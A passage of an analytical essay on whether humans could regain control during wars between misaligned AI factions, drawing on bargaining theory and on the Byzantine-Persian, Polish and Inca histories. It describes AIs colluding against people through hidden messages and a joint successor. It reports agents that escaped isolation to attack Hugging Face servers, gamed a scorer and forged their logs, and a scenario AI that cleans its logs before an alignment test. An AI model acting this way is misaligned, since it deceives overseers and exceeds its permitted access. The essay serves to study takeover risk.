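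Rivals can also fight because the odds are changing, even if they agree about them. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, so war is worth 0.4 to B, but A's chance of winning will be 80% next year. Next year A will refuse anything below 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves B with 0.36 at most. B does better by attacking now, unless A can hand over enough in the meantime to make up the difference. Both would prefer a permanent half-and-half split, but B cannot trust A to honour it. War becomes attractive to the declining side when the odds will shift by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as before.

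Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with more data and compute, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster once AIs improve themselves. He cites Fearon's later finding that rational rivals can often bargain their way through gradual changes in power, but that sudden changes are dangerous. Some concessions also shift power by themselves, and Goldstein gives the examples of an AI's right to improve itself and people's right to switch it off. Between AI factions, compute is the obvious example, because a faction that gives up data centres for peace has less compute with which to defend the rest. Goldstein proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, and the scenario's treaty imposes one by freezing AI development until Consensus-1 can police it.

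War would have to be very destructive to exhaust the factions, and rational factions have the most reason to avoid that kind of war. By the formula, if a war would destroy half the prize or more, the threshold is at least 100 percentage points. No disagreement about the odds or shift in them can then make war worthwhile for rivals who understand how destructive it would be.

But *d* depends on what the AIs want. A war could wreck nine tenths of the factions' chips and power stations and leave the galaxies untouched. For an AI that mainly wants the galaxies, *d* is then close to zero, and even a small disagreement about the odds of winning could start a war that ruined both sides on Earth. The risk that people would win could still hold such AIs back. If both thought that a war would give people a 30% chance of taking everything, then 30% of the prize would be at risk, and their estimates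 of the odds would have to differ by 43 points before they fought.

Goldstein also considers how far a war goes once it begins. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. It therefore makes sense for a side to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have found restraint easier when there was an obvious line to stop at, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share such lines, since AIs may have no cities or civilians. Two AI factions that both depended on data centres might find one more easily, for instance by sparing each other's largest sites. They could then fight for years without exhausting themselves, however much this harmed the people caught between them.

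### Would misaligned AIs unite against people?

Deals between AIs, if they are possible, may come at people's expense. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues this in reply to people who hope to stay safe by having misaligned AIs supervise one another. It argues that superintelligent AIs would reason in similar ways and could predict each other's choices without communicating. They could also hide messages in ordinary text, inspect each other's code, and jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own. People could not join such a pact, because they could not check whether the successor had their values too. In the scenario, Consensus-1 is a similar successor.

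The essay's main point is that powerful parties talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to the weak. In its example, a tribe tries to play two industrial nations that want its land against each other. The tribe makes a sensible offer to one of them. Before the next meeting, the two nations have met many times, worked out what the tribe is doing, and used its offer to bargain with each other. They end up making a deal even though they hate each other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws a similar lesson from the European division of Africa.

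One commenter on the essay objected that misaligned AIs are just as misaligned with each other, and that any partly aligned AIs would form a coalition with people. In that case, the commenter argued, the misaligned AIs would unite only out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Similarly, in the scenario, two misaligned AIs join forces because the United States and Elara-3 are stronger. The commenter added that rival colonisers fought each other constantly, and that it mattered which of them a people sided with, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. The essay's author asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by cleverly playing the colonisers against each other. The commenter claimed only that their fortunes had varied greatly, and neither of them gave an example of the weaker party ending up in charge.

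This kind of pact also requires the AIs to be able to build a joint successor that reliably has the goals they agreed on, which is the alignment problem that people have so far failed to solve. Each AI would also have to be sure that no partner had tampered with the design. Even in the scenario, the three AIs are only "fairly certain" that Consensus-1 will respect their bargain. Factions that cannot yet build and verify such a successor have to rely on needing each other, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do, or on inspections and cut cables. War between AI factions therefore seems most likely in an intermediate period, when they are strong enough to fight but cannot yet make promises that the others can check.

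### What real AI agents have done

Real AI agents have already organised themselves without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. Over five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

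Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They believed Hugging Face's servers held clues to how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% soon joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

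The cooperation was elaborate, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments and others passing on parts of theirs. The agents invented signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, though they sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks because the results would help the rest. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

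This is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can form a faction quickly, but much weaker evidence about how rival factions would treat each other. All the agents ran on OpenAI models, so they shared much of their training. They also had the same goal and nothing to divide, since an agent lost nothing by sharing a trick it had discovered. Even the agents that sacrificed themselves gave up less than it sounds, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one agent under pressure to volunteer was told that its own score was already beyond saving. A closer test would use models from different developers, with opposed goals, and make them divide something scarce.

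METR also found evidence that bears on whether rivals could verify a deal. The agents expected the scorer to read the records of what they had done, so they worked out how to falsify them. One technique let an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained such fakes. As far as METR could tell, these were all small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful ones. Veld's Agent-4 similarly cleans its logs before the alignment test. AI factions that planned to keep the peace by reading each other's records would have to detect forgeries by an opponent at least as capable as these agents.

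## The Arab conquests after the Byzantine-Persian war of 602-628

The AIs in Veld's scenario settle before they wear each other out. Early in the seventh century, the Byzantine and Persian empires fought until they had worn each other out, and the Arabs then destroyed Persia and took Byzantium's richest provinces. This is the usual historical example of a bystander gaining from its neighbours' exhaustion. Byzantium, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, ruled Anatolia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt from Constantinople. Persia, under the Sasanian dynasty, ruled Iraq and Iran from Ctesiphon, near modern Baghdad. Arabia lay to their south, and its rival tribes had never formed a single lasting state.

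### The war and the peace

In 602 an army officer named Phocas overthrew and killed the Byzantine emperor Maurice, an ally of the Persian king Khosrow II. According to The Spectator's *The war that changed the world* (2021), the murder gave Khosrow an excuse to reverse a harsh settlement that Persia had accepted a decade earlier. The Oxford historian James Howard-Johnston, author of the fullest modern history of the war, *The Last Great War of Antiquity*, sees a further motive. A Turkic empire east of Persia had become stronger than Persia, and Khosrow wanted to deal with the Byzantines before he faced the Turks. But it was the Arabs who conquered Persia after the war.

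The Persians attacked along the whole frontier in 603, and civil war in Byzantium helped them. Heraclius, the son of the governor of North Africa, rebelled and killed the emperor Phocas in 610, and when Phocas's brother revolted, the Persians broke through. They stormed Jerusalem in 614, reached the strait opposite Constantinople in 615 and later occupied Egypt. Heraclius began his counter-offensive in 622 and destroyed a Persian field army two years later. In 626 Constantinople held out against the Persians and the Avars, a nomadic people from the Balkans. Heraclius then marched towards Ctesiphon, and in February 628 Persian nobles deposed and killed their king, Khosrow.

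Heraclius asked for moderate terms. According to TheCollector's *What Is 'The Last Great War of Antiquity'?*, Persia returned the conquered territories, prisoners and relics taken from Jerusalem, and paid reparations. The terms were harder to carry out, because the Persian troops in the Byzantine provinces did not recognise the new king and Heraclius had to negotiate with them separately. This took two years, according to Andrew Montiveo's book review *The Last Great War of Antiquity, James Howard-Johnson*. After a quarter of a century of fighting, neither empire had gained significant territory.

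Common estimates are that more than 200,000 people died on each side, although nobody has reliable figures. Byzantium had gone without the taxes of Syria, Palestine and Egypt for a decade or more, and its government had melted down church plate and bronze monuments to pay soldiers. Persia had lost several armies, and its political order then broke down. More than a dozen people claimed the throne within four years, including the general Shahrbaraz, who held it for forty days in 630.

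| Year | Byzantium | Persia |
|---|---|---|
| 628 | Wins the war and begins to recover its provinces | Loses its king and slides into civil war |
| 632 | Is still restoring its rule in Syria and Egypt | Crowns Yazdegerd III, the last Sasanian king |
| 636 | Loses to the Arabs at the river Yarmouk | Loses to the Arabs at al-Qadisiyya in Iraq |
| 637 | Is retreating from Syria | Loses Ctesiphon |
| 642 | Loses Egypt | Loses its last large army at Nahavand |
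| 651 | Keeps Constantinople and most of Anatolia | Yazdegerd dies and the dynasty ends |

The Byzantines and Persians had been at peace for eight years when the Arabs defeated them both in 636. The two empires fought the Arabs separately, and each lost its decisive battle within months of the other.

### How exhaustion turned into defeat

The historian Walter Kaegi estimates in *Byzantium and the Early Islamic Conquests* (1992) that Byzantium still had between 98,000 and 130,000 soldiers around 630, compared with a contemporary guess of 150,000 in the previous century. But most of them were guarding Egypt, Africa, Italy, the Balkans or the Persian frontier, and Kaegi thinks the government could send perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 regular troops against the Arabs. Its best units were near Constantinople, more than 1,600 kilometres from the first clashes, or about two months' march at 25 to 30 kilometres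 a day. The three provinces of Palestine and neighbouring Arabia, where the Arabs first attacked, had 5,000 soldiers or fewer.

Money was the more serious shortage. After the victory of 628, officials refused to pay the army's waggoners at Ctesiphon, who got their back pay only after travelling to Constantinople. A few years later an official near Gaza refused to pay Arab allies their usual stipends. That story may be unreliable, because Byzantine chroniclers who wanted to protect Heraclius's reputation blamed the defeats on anyone or anything else, including this official, mutinous Armenian soldiers and a dust storm. Kaegi nevertheless accepts that the shortage was real. Heraclius even put his treasurer in command of the army in Syria, apparently to reassure the soldiers that they would be paid. In 636 local officials could not or would not feed the large army that had gathered in southern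 Syria, and its discipline broke down before the battle of Yarmouk.

Some of the weaknesses the Arabs exploited predated the long war. Both empires had used Arab client kingdoms to guard the desert frontier, the Ghassanids on the Byzantine side and the Lakhmids on the Persian side. Maurice exiled the Ghassanid leader in 581 and cut off his people's subsidies, and the Lakhmid king died in 602, probably on Khosrow's orders. By the early 630s the Ghassanids were again among Byzantium's main Arab allies, but Byzantium struggled to pay the allies it depended on. Kaegi thinks these allies may have outnumbered the regular troops available in the region by two to five times.

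Syria's towns were also used to negotiating terms with invaders. Many had done so when Persia attacked in 540, and again in the war of 602-628. The law forbade civilians to own weapons, and the government had no plans for them to resist. Towns that had spent most of the previous two decades under Persian rule had little reason to fight the Arabs for a government that had just returned.

The Arabs were in an easier position than the two empires. Little of the war had been fought in Arabia, although Arab tribes had fought for both sides. Muhammad united much of the peninsula before his death in 632, and his successor, Abu Bakr, defeated the tribes that then broke away. Within a few years, the Arabs were invading both empires from a state that had not existed when the war began.

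Fred Donner's *The Early Islamic Conquests* (1981) explains how that state kept its soldiers. At first it barred former rebels from its armies, but when it ran short of men in Iraq, the next caliph, Umar, let them in and kept their chiefs out of command. He paid regular stipends, so anyone who rebelled lost an income. Officials used tribal chiefs to keep track of individual soldiers, because a man could desert a military unit more easily than he could hide from his own relatives. The state also hired enemy deserters, at a time when Byzantium was turning away its Arab allies. Some Persian cavalrymen changed sides and received the highest stipend, 2,000 dirhams a year.

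### How much did exhaustion explain?

Donner agrees that the empires' exhaustion made the conquests easier, as did confusion in the Persian royal house, floods in southern Iraq and discontented subjects in both empires. But he attributes the conquests mainly to the organisation of the new state, and suggests that the Arabs might have had great success even if the empires had not just fought each other.

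According to Montiveo's summary, Howard-Johnston argues that both empires came out of the war with large veteran armies and intact economies, and that they lost mainly because of "the strength and sagacity" of the Arabs. Montiveo calls this a lazy conclusion to an otherwise thorough book and says it ignores accounts of Heraclius's mental decline in the 630s. Conor Whately's more sympathetic review, *James Howard-Johnston, The Last Great War of Antiquity* (2022), describes a narrower claim, that Byzantium was less worn out than historians usually suppose, while Persia was in a more precarious state.

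Kaegi takes a position between these two. He finds it hard to measure how exhausted Byzantium was. The Persians had devastated Anatolia and sacked Jerusalem, but they had left many towns in Syria and Palestine alone, and local recovery had begun. He thinks the empire was unstable but not close to collapse, and that with more time it could have either recovered or grown weaker.

Howard-Johnston could be right about the empire's soldiers and farms while Kaegi is right about its finances. An empire with experienced soldiers and working farms can still lose a campaign because it cannot collect enough money and grain in the year it needs them. Kaegi's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the church plate was melted down during the war with Persia, and the army at Yarmouk went hungry partly because southern Syria had never had to supply so many troops.

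Plague is a weaker explanation for the timing of the conquests. It had returned repeatedly since 541, and Kaegi estimates that the population of the Byzantine Empire's Greek-speaking east was 20% to 40% lower in 630 than at its height in the second century, though he does not separate the effects of plague from those of war and other causes. Plague must have left both empires with fewer taxpayers and recruits, but neither lost a province to Arabia in the sixty years of plague before 602.

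Persia's civil war was more a part of its exhaustion than a separate explanation for the conquests, because the nobles turned on Khosrow when he was losing. Arab organisation is a separate explanation, but the historical record cannot separate its effect from that of exhaustion, because the empires became weak and Arabia became united within about five years of each other. Earlier wars between Byzantium and Persia had brought no conquest from Arabia, which suggests that weak empires were not enough without a state able to take advantage of them. There is no case of a united Arabia attacking two rested empires to show whether organisation alone would have been enough.

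### Why Byzantium survived

The best available evidence on that missing case is what happened to Byzantium afterwards. Its population fell from about 17 million in 600 to perhaps 7 million or fewer by the late seventh century, though it lost some of those people to Slavs and other invaders in Europe. Even so, it regrouped in Anatolia and held a frontier there against the Arab state that had destroyed Persia.

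Persia fell while Byzantium survived because Persia's generals and nobles did not obey their government. Heraclius ruled Byzantium until 641, while Persia went through a series of monarchs before it settled on Yazdegerd III, who had reigned for only four years when his army lost at al-Qadisiyya. Judged by physical damage alone, Persia should have been the stronger of the two. Persian armies had occupied a large part of Byzantium for years, whereas Persia's heartland was invaded mainly in the last years of the war.

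Geography also helps explain why Persia fell and Byzantium survived. Ctesiphon lay in open country close to the desert, and once it fell the Persian king had no comparable centre of money and administration. Constantinople was protected by the sea and enormous walls, and the Taurus mountains stood between Anatolia and Syria. Given these differences, even a well-governed Persia might have fallen. Still, Byzantium's survival suggests that an exhausted power can lose most of its territory and remain dangerous if it keeps its command structure and one defensible base. For an AI faction, a single hidden data centre with its own power supply might be such a base.

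### How far the case carries over

The Arab conquests show that a third party can win even when one of the rivals has clearly won their war. This is consistent with the square-law calculation, in which a much weaker third party needs two almost evenly matched rivals, because the Arabs were not much weaker in the decisive battles. The usual figures for al-Qadisiyya, which come from later chronicles, are 30,000 Arabs against 50,000 to 100,000 Persians, and good leadership could close even that gap. Byzantium had more troops in total but could not bring most of them to Syria.

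The Arabs also fought with the same sort of weapons as the empires. Donner finds that they had no technological advantage and were inferior in cavalry. But they were not far inferior in anything, which is what matters for people facing AI factions. Many Arabs had served as imperial auxiliaries and knew how those armies worked, and the conquerors could use captured Persian horsemen at once. People who captured a faction's chips might run an aligned AI on them, if they had one. A captured copy of a misaligned AI would be much less trustworthy than a cavalryman who fought for 2,000 dirhams.

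Most of Arabia had never been ruled by either empire. By the time the Arabs attacked, they had their own government, taxes and army, and neither empire had been in a position to stop them from building these. As late as 634, Arab raids took the patriarch of Jerusalem by surprise. By contrast, people trying to regain control would have to organise where AI factions that already held most power could watch them, or in whatever gaps the fighting left.

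Most importantly, the Arabs could live away from the battlefield, which people could not do in a war over the world's power stations, ports and data centres. They would be more like the townspeople of Syria, who lived through the Persian invasion, the Byzantine return and the Arab conquest. The exhaustion of the two empires left the Syrians paying taxes to a new ruler, but it did not give them control. The Poles also lived in a war zone, but they regained their independence in 1918.

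## Poland after the collapse of its three rulers, 1914-1939

Poland was not an independent state in 1914, because Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth between them at the end of the eighteenth century. Prussia's share later became part of Germany. When the three empires went to war, they fought largely on Polish land and with Polish conscripts.

### The partition and Piłsudski's forecast

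About 26 million Poles lived under foreign rule in 1911, according to *Seed Corn of a Future Army* (Latawski, 2016). Russia ruled 11.9 million of them, Austria-Hungary 8.1 million and Germany 6.1 million. Poles under Russian rule rebelled in 1830 and 1863 and lost both times. All three empires gained from keeping Poland divided, and they stood together on this for nearly 120 years. Prussia and Austria even fought a war in 1866 without either giving up its Poles. The fight condition therefore went unmet for more than a century before it held.

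The war of 1866 did weaken Austria's control, because the defeated empire soon gave its Polish province, Galicia, wide self-government. Galicia became the one place where Poles could openly train for war. Józef Piłsudski moved there after escaping from a Russian prison in 1901. He was a socialist who had spent five years in Siberian exile, but he wanted independence more than socialism.

Admirers credit Piłsudski with predicting how the war would end. In a Paris lecture in February 1914, he supposedly said that Germany and Austria-Hungary would defeat Russia, then lose to France and Britain, helped by America if necessary. Both defeats were needed to free all of Poland, because a German victory over Russia would have left Germany and Austria-Hungary holding their shares of the country.

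The evidence that Piłsudski made this prediction in the lecture is poor. Wolsza (1985), in *W sprawie prognoz Józefa Piłsudskiego dotyczących przebiegu I wojny*, traces the story mainly to the Russian revolutionary Viktor Chernov, who published his memories of the lecture in 1952, when the outcome was known. The historian Andrzej Garlicki rejects Chernov's account because journalists and police agents attended the lecture, and one agent's surviving report contains no such prediction. Others think Chernov confused the lecture with a confidential talk with one of Piłsudski's associates. Another associate, Walery Sławek, added a similar prediction to a 1913 interview with Piłsudski, but he did so in 1936, after both Piłsudski and the interviewer had died. Wolsza doubts that Sławek was present at the interview.

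Better evidence dates from before anyone knew the result. In the 1913 interview, which a newspaper printed at the time, Piłsudski says that his riflemen could tip the scales at the end of a war, when the warring sides were exhausted. Sławek wrote in a note of May 1917 that their principles since before the war had been the defeat of Russia by the Central Powers (Germany and Austria-Hungary), and then of the Central Powers by the West.

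Piłsudski probably did have this sequence in mind, but Marian Kukiel, a historian who had known him, recalled that he described it as the best case and not as something to rely on. The hope was not unusual. In July 1915 a Polish soldier in the German army wrote to his mother that the best result for Poland would be the complete defeat of one side and the exhaustion of the other.

### Bidding for Polish soldiers

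Austria-Hungary expected a war with Russia and wanted Polish help, so it let Poles in Galicia form paramilitary groups, which had at least 20,000 members by 1914. On 6 August that year, Piłsudski sent his first company, 144 riflemen, into Russian Poland to start a rising. He announced a national government in Warsaw that did not exist. Local people were afraid to join, and the rising never happened. Within three weeks Austria-Hungary had absorbed his men into its new Polish Legions.

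Besides the Legions, Piłsudski had the Polish Military Organisation, an underground army for spying and sabotage in Russian territory. Leśniewski (2014), in *Piłsudski, Józef*, writes that by 1915 Piłsudski already expected to disband the Legions eventually and develop the underground army further.

The empires meanwhile competed for Polish loyalty. In August 1914 the Russian commander-in-chief promised to reunite the Polish lands, with self-government under the tsar. Germany and Austria-Hungary went further in November 1916 and promised an independent Poland, chiefly because they wanted recruits, but their Polish army reached only about 9,000 men. When they demanded an oath of allegiance to the two emperors in July 1917, Piłsudski told his soldiers to refuse. The Germans imprisoned him in Magdeburg, which made him a hero to many Poles who had distrusted his service with Austria-Hungary.

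All the separate Polish units of the war, including those that France and Russia sponsored, had about 65,000 men combined at their peaks, while the three empires conscripted more than two million Poles into their ordinary armies. The rulers armed and trained Poles because they needed their labour and military service. An AI faction that still depended on human workers might have to compete for their support in a similar way, but a self-sufficient one would have no reason to arm anyone.

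The Allies did not come out in favour of a Polish state until June 1918. Roman Dmowski, Piłsudski's nationalist rival, had hoped to win concessions from Russia and then went west to lobby its allies. According to Gałęzowski's *Sprawa polska od nieistnienia do warunku pokoju europejskiego*, Dmowski failed to interest the French and British governments until the Russian revolution of February 1917. Until then they could not support Polish independence without offending Russia. Days before the tsar's government fell, France secretly accepted Russia's claim to whatever Polish land Russia could occupy. Once Russia had dropped out of the war, a Polish state became useful to France as a check on Germany.

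### November 1918

By March 1918 Germany and Austria-Hungary had defeated Russia, which gave up its Polish provinces in the peace, and they occupied all of Poland. The parity condition had failed, and if the war had ended then, the Poles would have had two rulers instead of three. France, Britain and the United States prevented this by defeating Germany in the west. In a war between two AI factions, people would have no such outside power unless an aligned AI or some third faction took its place.

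Austria-Hungary then broke up within a few weeks, and Poles took over the administration of Galicia. On 7 November socialists declared a government in Lublin. Germany released Piłsudski on 8 November, and he reached Warsaw two days later. On 11 November the Regency Council, which Germany and Austria-Hungary had set up to govern their Polish kingdom, gave him command of its forces, and Poles disarmed the German garrison in the city. On 14 November the council dissolved itself and handed him all its powers. The Lublin government accepted him too, and by 22 November he was provisional head of state.

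The German soldiers in Warsaw still had their weapons, but their emperor had abdicated on 9 November 1918, their country had lost the war, and most of them wanted to go home. Human armies can stop fighting long before they run out of ammunition, so the Poles took over far more easily than one would expect from the number of guns. Nobody knows whether the copies of an AI would lose the will to fight in the same way.

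The Allies distrusted Piłsudski, who had fought on the other side, but France had recognised Dmowski's committee in Paris, so Piłsudski made a deal with Dmowski. Piłsudski stayed head of state and Dmowski represented Poland at the peace conference. Szlanta's *A Seminal “Anti-Catastrophe”?* quotes a later passage in which Dmowski marvelled that Poland was present at the conference while all three powers that had divided it were absent.

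### The cost

Poles fought Poles throughout the war. Latawski's estimates for the three armies are as follows.

| Army | Poles who served | Poles who died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 850,000 | 130,000 | 15% |
| Austro-Hungarian | 720,000 | 86,000 | 12% |
| Russian | up to 750,000 | 60,000 | 8% |

These figures add up to 276,000 dead, although Latawski gives a total of 387,000. Szlanta puts the total at 400,000, with another 800,000 wounded, and Aspen Institute CE's *An Overlooked War* quotes the historian Adam Zamoyski's figure of about 450,000. The Russian figure is the least certain, because record-keeping broke down during the revolution.

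The war also wrecked the country. Borodziej and Górny estimate that three battles around the town of Przasnysz in 1914 and 1915 left far more than 100,000 soldiers dead, wounded or missing. When the Russians retreated, they took factory equipment and drove about 800,000 people east. The Germans then dismantled much of the remaining industry, partly to get copper and other metals for war production. By one common estimate, output fell to a fifth of its pre-war level, and the war destroyed 1.8 million buildings and half the bridges.

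The occupiers took food and fuel as well. In one year Austria-Hungary shipped 6,000 wagons of grain, 14,000 wagons of potatoes, 19,000 horses and 300,000 wagons of coal out of Russian Poland, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years. Hunger and epidemics continued after the armistice. Typhus infected hundreds of thousands of people in 1919 and 1920, and American relief workers fed more than a million Polish children.

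Estimates put civilian and military deaths at about 1.1 million, or roughly one person in twenty-five. This was a terrible loss, but most people survived, including priests, local officials and veterans, and they still had their farms. The Poles met the survival condition although they had lost most of their industry. This was easier for them than it would be for people in a modern city because many were peasants who grew their own food.

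### Defending the window

Independence brought more fighting. Poles fought Ukrainians for Lviv from the first days of November 1918, rose against the Germans around Poznań in December, and later clashed with Lithuania. The greatest danger came from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war against the Whites, many of whom wanted the old empire back.

Piłsudski had some influence over who won the Russian Civil War. He refused to join the foreign intervention against the Bolsheviks because he thought the Whites were more dangerous to Poland. He was in the position of the kingmaker in the three-sided models. The Bolsheviks won and were soon strong enough to threaten Poland.

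Poland and its Ukrainian ally Symon Petliura attacked first, in April 1920, and took Kiev on 7 May. The Red Army drove them back to the outskirts of Warsaw by August, only 21 months after independence. Each side had a little over 100,000 soldiers in the battle that followed. The Soviet side lost more than 110,000 men in Piłsudski's counter-attack, most of them captured or interned in Germany after fleeing there. Poland lost about 40,000 men, most of them wounded. After another Polish victory on the river Neman, the two countries agreed on a border in the Treaty of Riga on 18 March 1921.

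Poland could fight this war because the empires had trained most of its officers. It had 850,000 men under arms in August 1920 and a million that autumn. By Latawski's figures, 25,000 of its officers came from the Russian army, 12,000 to 15,000 from the Austro-Hungarian and 1,000 from the German, compared with about 2,500 from Piłsudski's Legions and at most 1,750 from the Polish army in France. About nine in ten had therefore trained under a former ruler. Latawski thinks rebuilding the army would have been nearly impossible without such experienced men.

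The Legions mattered more for politics because they gave Piłsudski followers and a reputation. As a result, the rival Polish governments of November 1918 could all accept him. Persia had no such person after Khosrow's death.

### How the window closed

Piłsudski expected both Germany and Russia to try to recover the territory they had lost. He proposed a federation of Poland, Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states, which together might have been strong enough to resist them. Most of the others did not want to join, and Poland was soon in border disputes with several of its neighbours. He gave up his offices in 1922, took power again in a coup in 1926, and signed non-aggression pacts with the Soviet Union in 1932 and with Germany in 1934. He died in 1935.

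On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland between them. Germany invaded on 1 September and the Soviet Union on 17 September. Britain and France declared war on Germany but did little to help Poland. Organised resistance ended in early October, just under 21 years after Poland regained its independence.

The First World War brought down the governments of Poland's rulers and broke up their armies, but it left Germany and Russia with most of what makes a great power. Hardly any of the fighting touched Germany's industrial regions. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, but the limit held only while other countries enforced it, and Germany openly abandoned it in 1935. By 1939 Poland had about 35 million people, against nearly 80 million in Germany and some 170 million in the Soviet Union.

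Poland on its own could not have prevented Germany and Russia from recovering, since it was never strong enough to occupy either. People who regained control after a war between AI factions might be able to prevent a recovery by seizing or destroying the factions' remaining chips while the factions were weak. If they instead settled for independence alongside a damaged faction, they would be in Poland's position, and the faction might recover in less than twenty years.

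The 1939 pact also shows that hostility between two powers does little to protect a country between them. Germany and the Soviet Union had opposed ideologies and had backed opposite sides in the Spanish Civil War, which had ended only that spring, yet they divided Poland before they fought each other. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later, there was no Polish state left to take advantage of the war.

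## The Inca during the Spanish civil wars in Peru, 1536-1572

The Arabs and the Poles both gained from wars between stronger powers. The Inca had a similar chance in 1537, when their Spanish conquerors began fighting one another, but they never recovered their empire. The Spaniards fought each other on and off until 1554, and in 1572 they destroyed the last Inca state.

Francisco Pizarro had himself profited from an Inca war. Huáscar and Atahualpa, two sons of the emperor Huayna Capac, fought over the throne after he died in the 1520s. Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited him to a meeting and took him hostage. Pizarro later killed him and occupied the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Andeans who had opposed Atahualpa. Atahualpa's army was still large, so exhaustion from the war explains little of Pizarro's success. He won mainly by capturing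 the man who commanded it.

### The siege and the civil wars

The Spaniards crowned another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco Inca, as a puppet emperor. Pizarro's brothers abused him and demanded gold, and in May 1536 he rebelled and besieged Cuzco. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city, together with Andean allies. Manco's generals destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and attacked Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast. In January 1537 Hernando Pizarro tried to break the siege by attacking Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo with about 100 Spaniards and 30,000 Andean auxiliaries, but Manco beat him.

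Manco's soldiers were mostly farmers, and many went home to plant. In April 1537 Diego de Almagro, Francisco Pizarro's former partner, returned from a failed expedition to Chile. He claimed that Cuzco was in the territory the king had granted him, seized the city and imprisoned two of the Pizarro brothers. He had tried to win Manco over, but the talks failed, so he crowned Manco's half-brother Paullu instead. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep, forested mountains north-west of Cuzco. Almagro's men pursued him there that summer, although Almagro had not yet settled his quarrel with the Pizarros.

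The Pizarros defeated Almagro at Las Salinas, just outside Cuzco, in April 1538 and executed him in July. His followers murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541. A governor sent by the king defeated them at Chupas in 1542 and executed Almagro's son. In 1544 Gonzalo Pizarro led the settlers in a revolt against royal laws that limited their power over Andean labourers. His army killed the king's viceroy in 1546. The next royal envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, won over most of Gonzalo's men with pardons and had Gonzalo beheaded in 1548. The last civil war, a revolt led by Francisco Hernández Girón, ended in his defeat in 1554.

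### Why the Spaniards did not exhaust themselves

| Battle | Winner's force | Loser's force | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Salinas, 1538 | 700 | 500 | 9 among the winners, 120 among the losers |
| Chupas, 1542 | uncertain | uncertain | at least 200 among the losers |
| Jaquijahuana, 1548 | 1,600 | 900 | 1 among the winners, 15 among the losers |

At Las Salinas, the Pizarros' 700 men beat Almagro's 500 and lost only nine, because most of Almagro's men fled or surrendered once they saw that they were losing. By Lanchester's square law, the winners would have lost about 210 men if the two forces had been equally effective and had fought to the end. At Jaquijahuana, about 800 of Gonzalo's 900 men deserted or fell into royal hands. Chroniclers describe Andeans gathering on the hills above Las Salinas to watch the Spaniards kill each other. Afterwards the Andeans stripped the dead, but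 the winning army was still nearly intact, so they had no ruined army to attack.

The civil wars therefore changed who commanded the Spaniards much more than how many there were. Both sides claimed to be acting for the king, so a defeated soldier could join the victor without giving up his beliefs, and often without losing his property. This gave the victor a bigger army. An AI faction that captured its rival's chips would gain in the same way.

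More men also kept arriving by sea. During Manco's rebellion, Francisco Pizarro asked Spanish colonies from Panama to Mexico for help. By common estimates, Peru had about 4,000 Spaniards in the early 1540s and 8,000 by the mid-1550s, despite the wars in between. The Spaniards who fought each other were a small part of a much larger power, and if the settlers killed a governor, the king could send another.

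The most important difference between Peru and a world war between AI factions is that Spain could send replacements to Peru, while no outside power could do so in a world war. A war over one region would be more like Peru if the factions' factories elsewhere kept working, and so would a world war that left one powerful faction neutral. Peru is therefore strong evidence that exhausting the factions in one region would not be enough for people to regain control, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the factions ruined each other everywhere.

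### Andeans on every side

The Inca had conquered most of their empire within about a century, and many of their subjects resented the tribute and labour that Cuzco demanded. The Cañari, Chachapoya and Huanca peoples sided with the Spaniards early and kept helping them. During the civil wars both Spanish sides used Andean porters, food and soldiers, so villages lost labour and food whichever side won. The Spaniards could not have kept armies in the mountains without this help, but nobody could withdraw it from both sides at once.

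The Inca nobility was divided too. Part of the division dated from the war between Huáscar and Atahualpa, and the Spaniards widened it by offering titles to cooperative princes. Paullu kept his position in Cuzco by moving to the winning side. He supported Almagro, then joined the Pizarros after Las Salinas and helped Gonzalo hunt for Manco in Vilcabamba in 1539. Nobles in Cuzco would have had to give up a comfortable life under Spanish rule with Paullu to join Manco in exile and war.

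Manco tried to use the Spaniards' divisions. By some accounts he sent captured armour and weapons to Almagro's son before the battle of Chupas, and he sheltered several of Almagro's followers after that defeat. In 1544 or early 1545 those refugees stabbed him to death, apparently hoping to earn a pardon. His heir, Sayri Túpac, was still a child, so the Inca had nobody who could take advantage of the Spaniards' most serious civil war, which had just begun.

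### Disease and the size of the population

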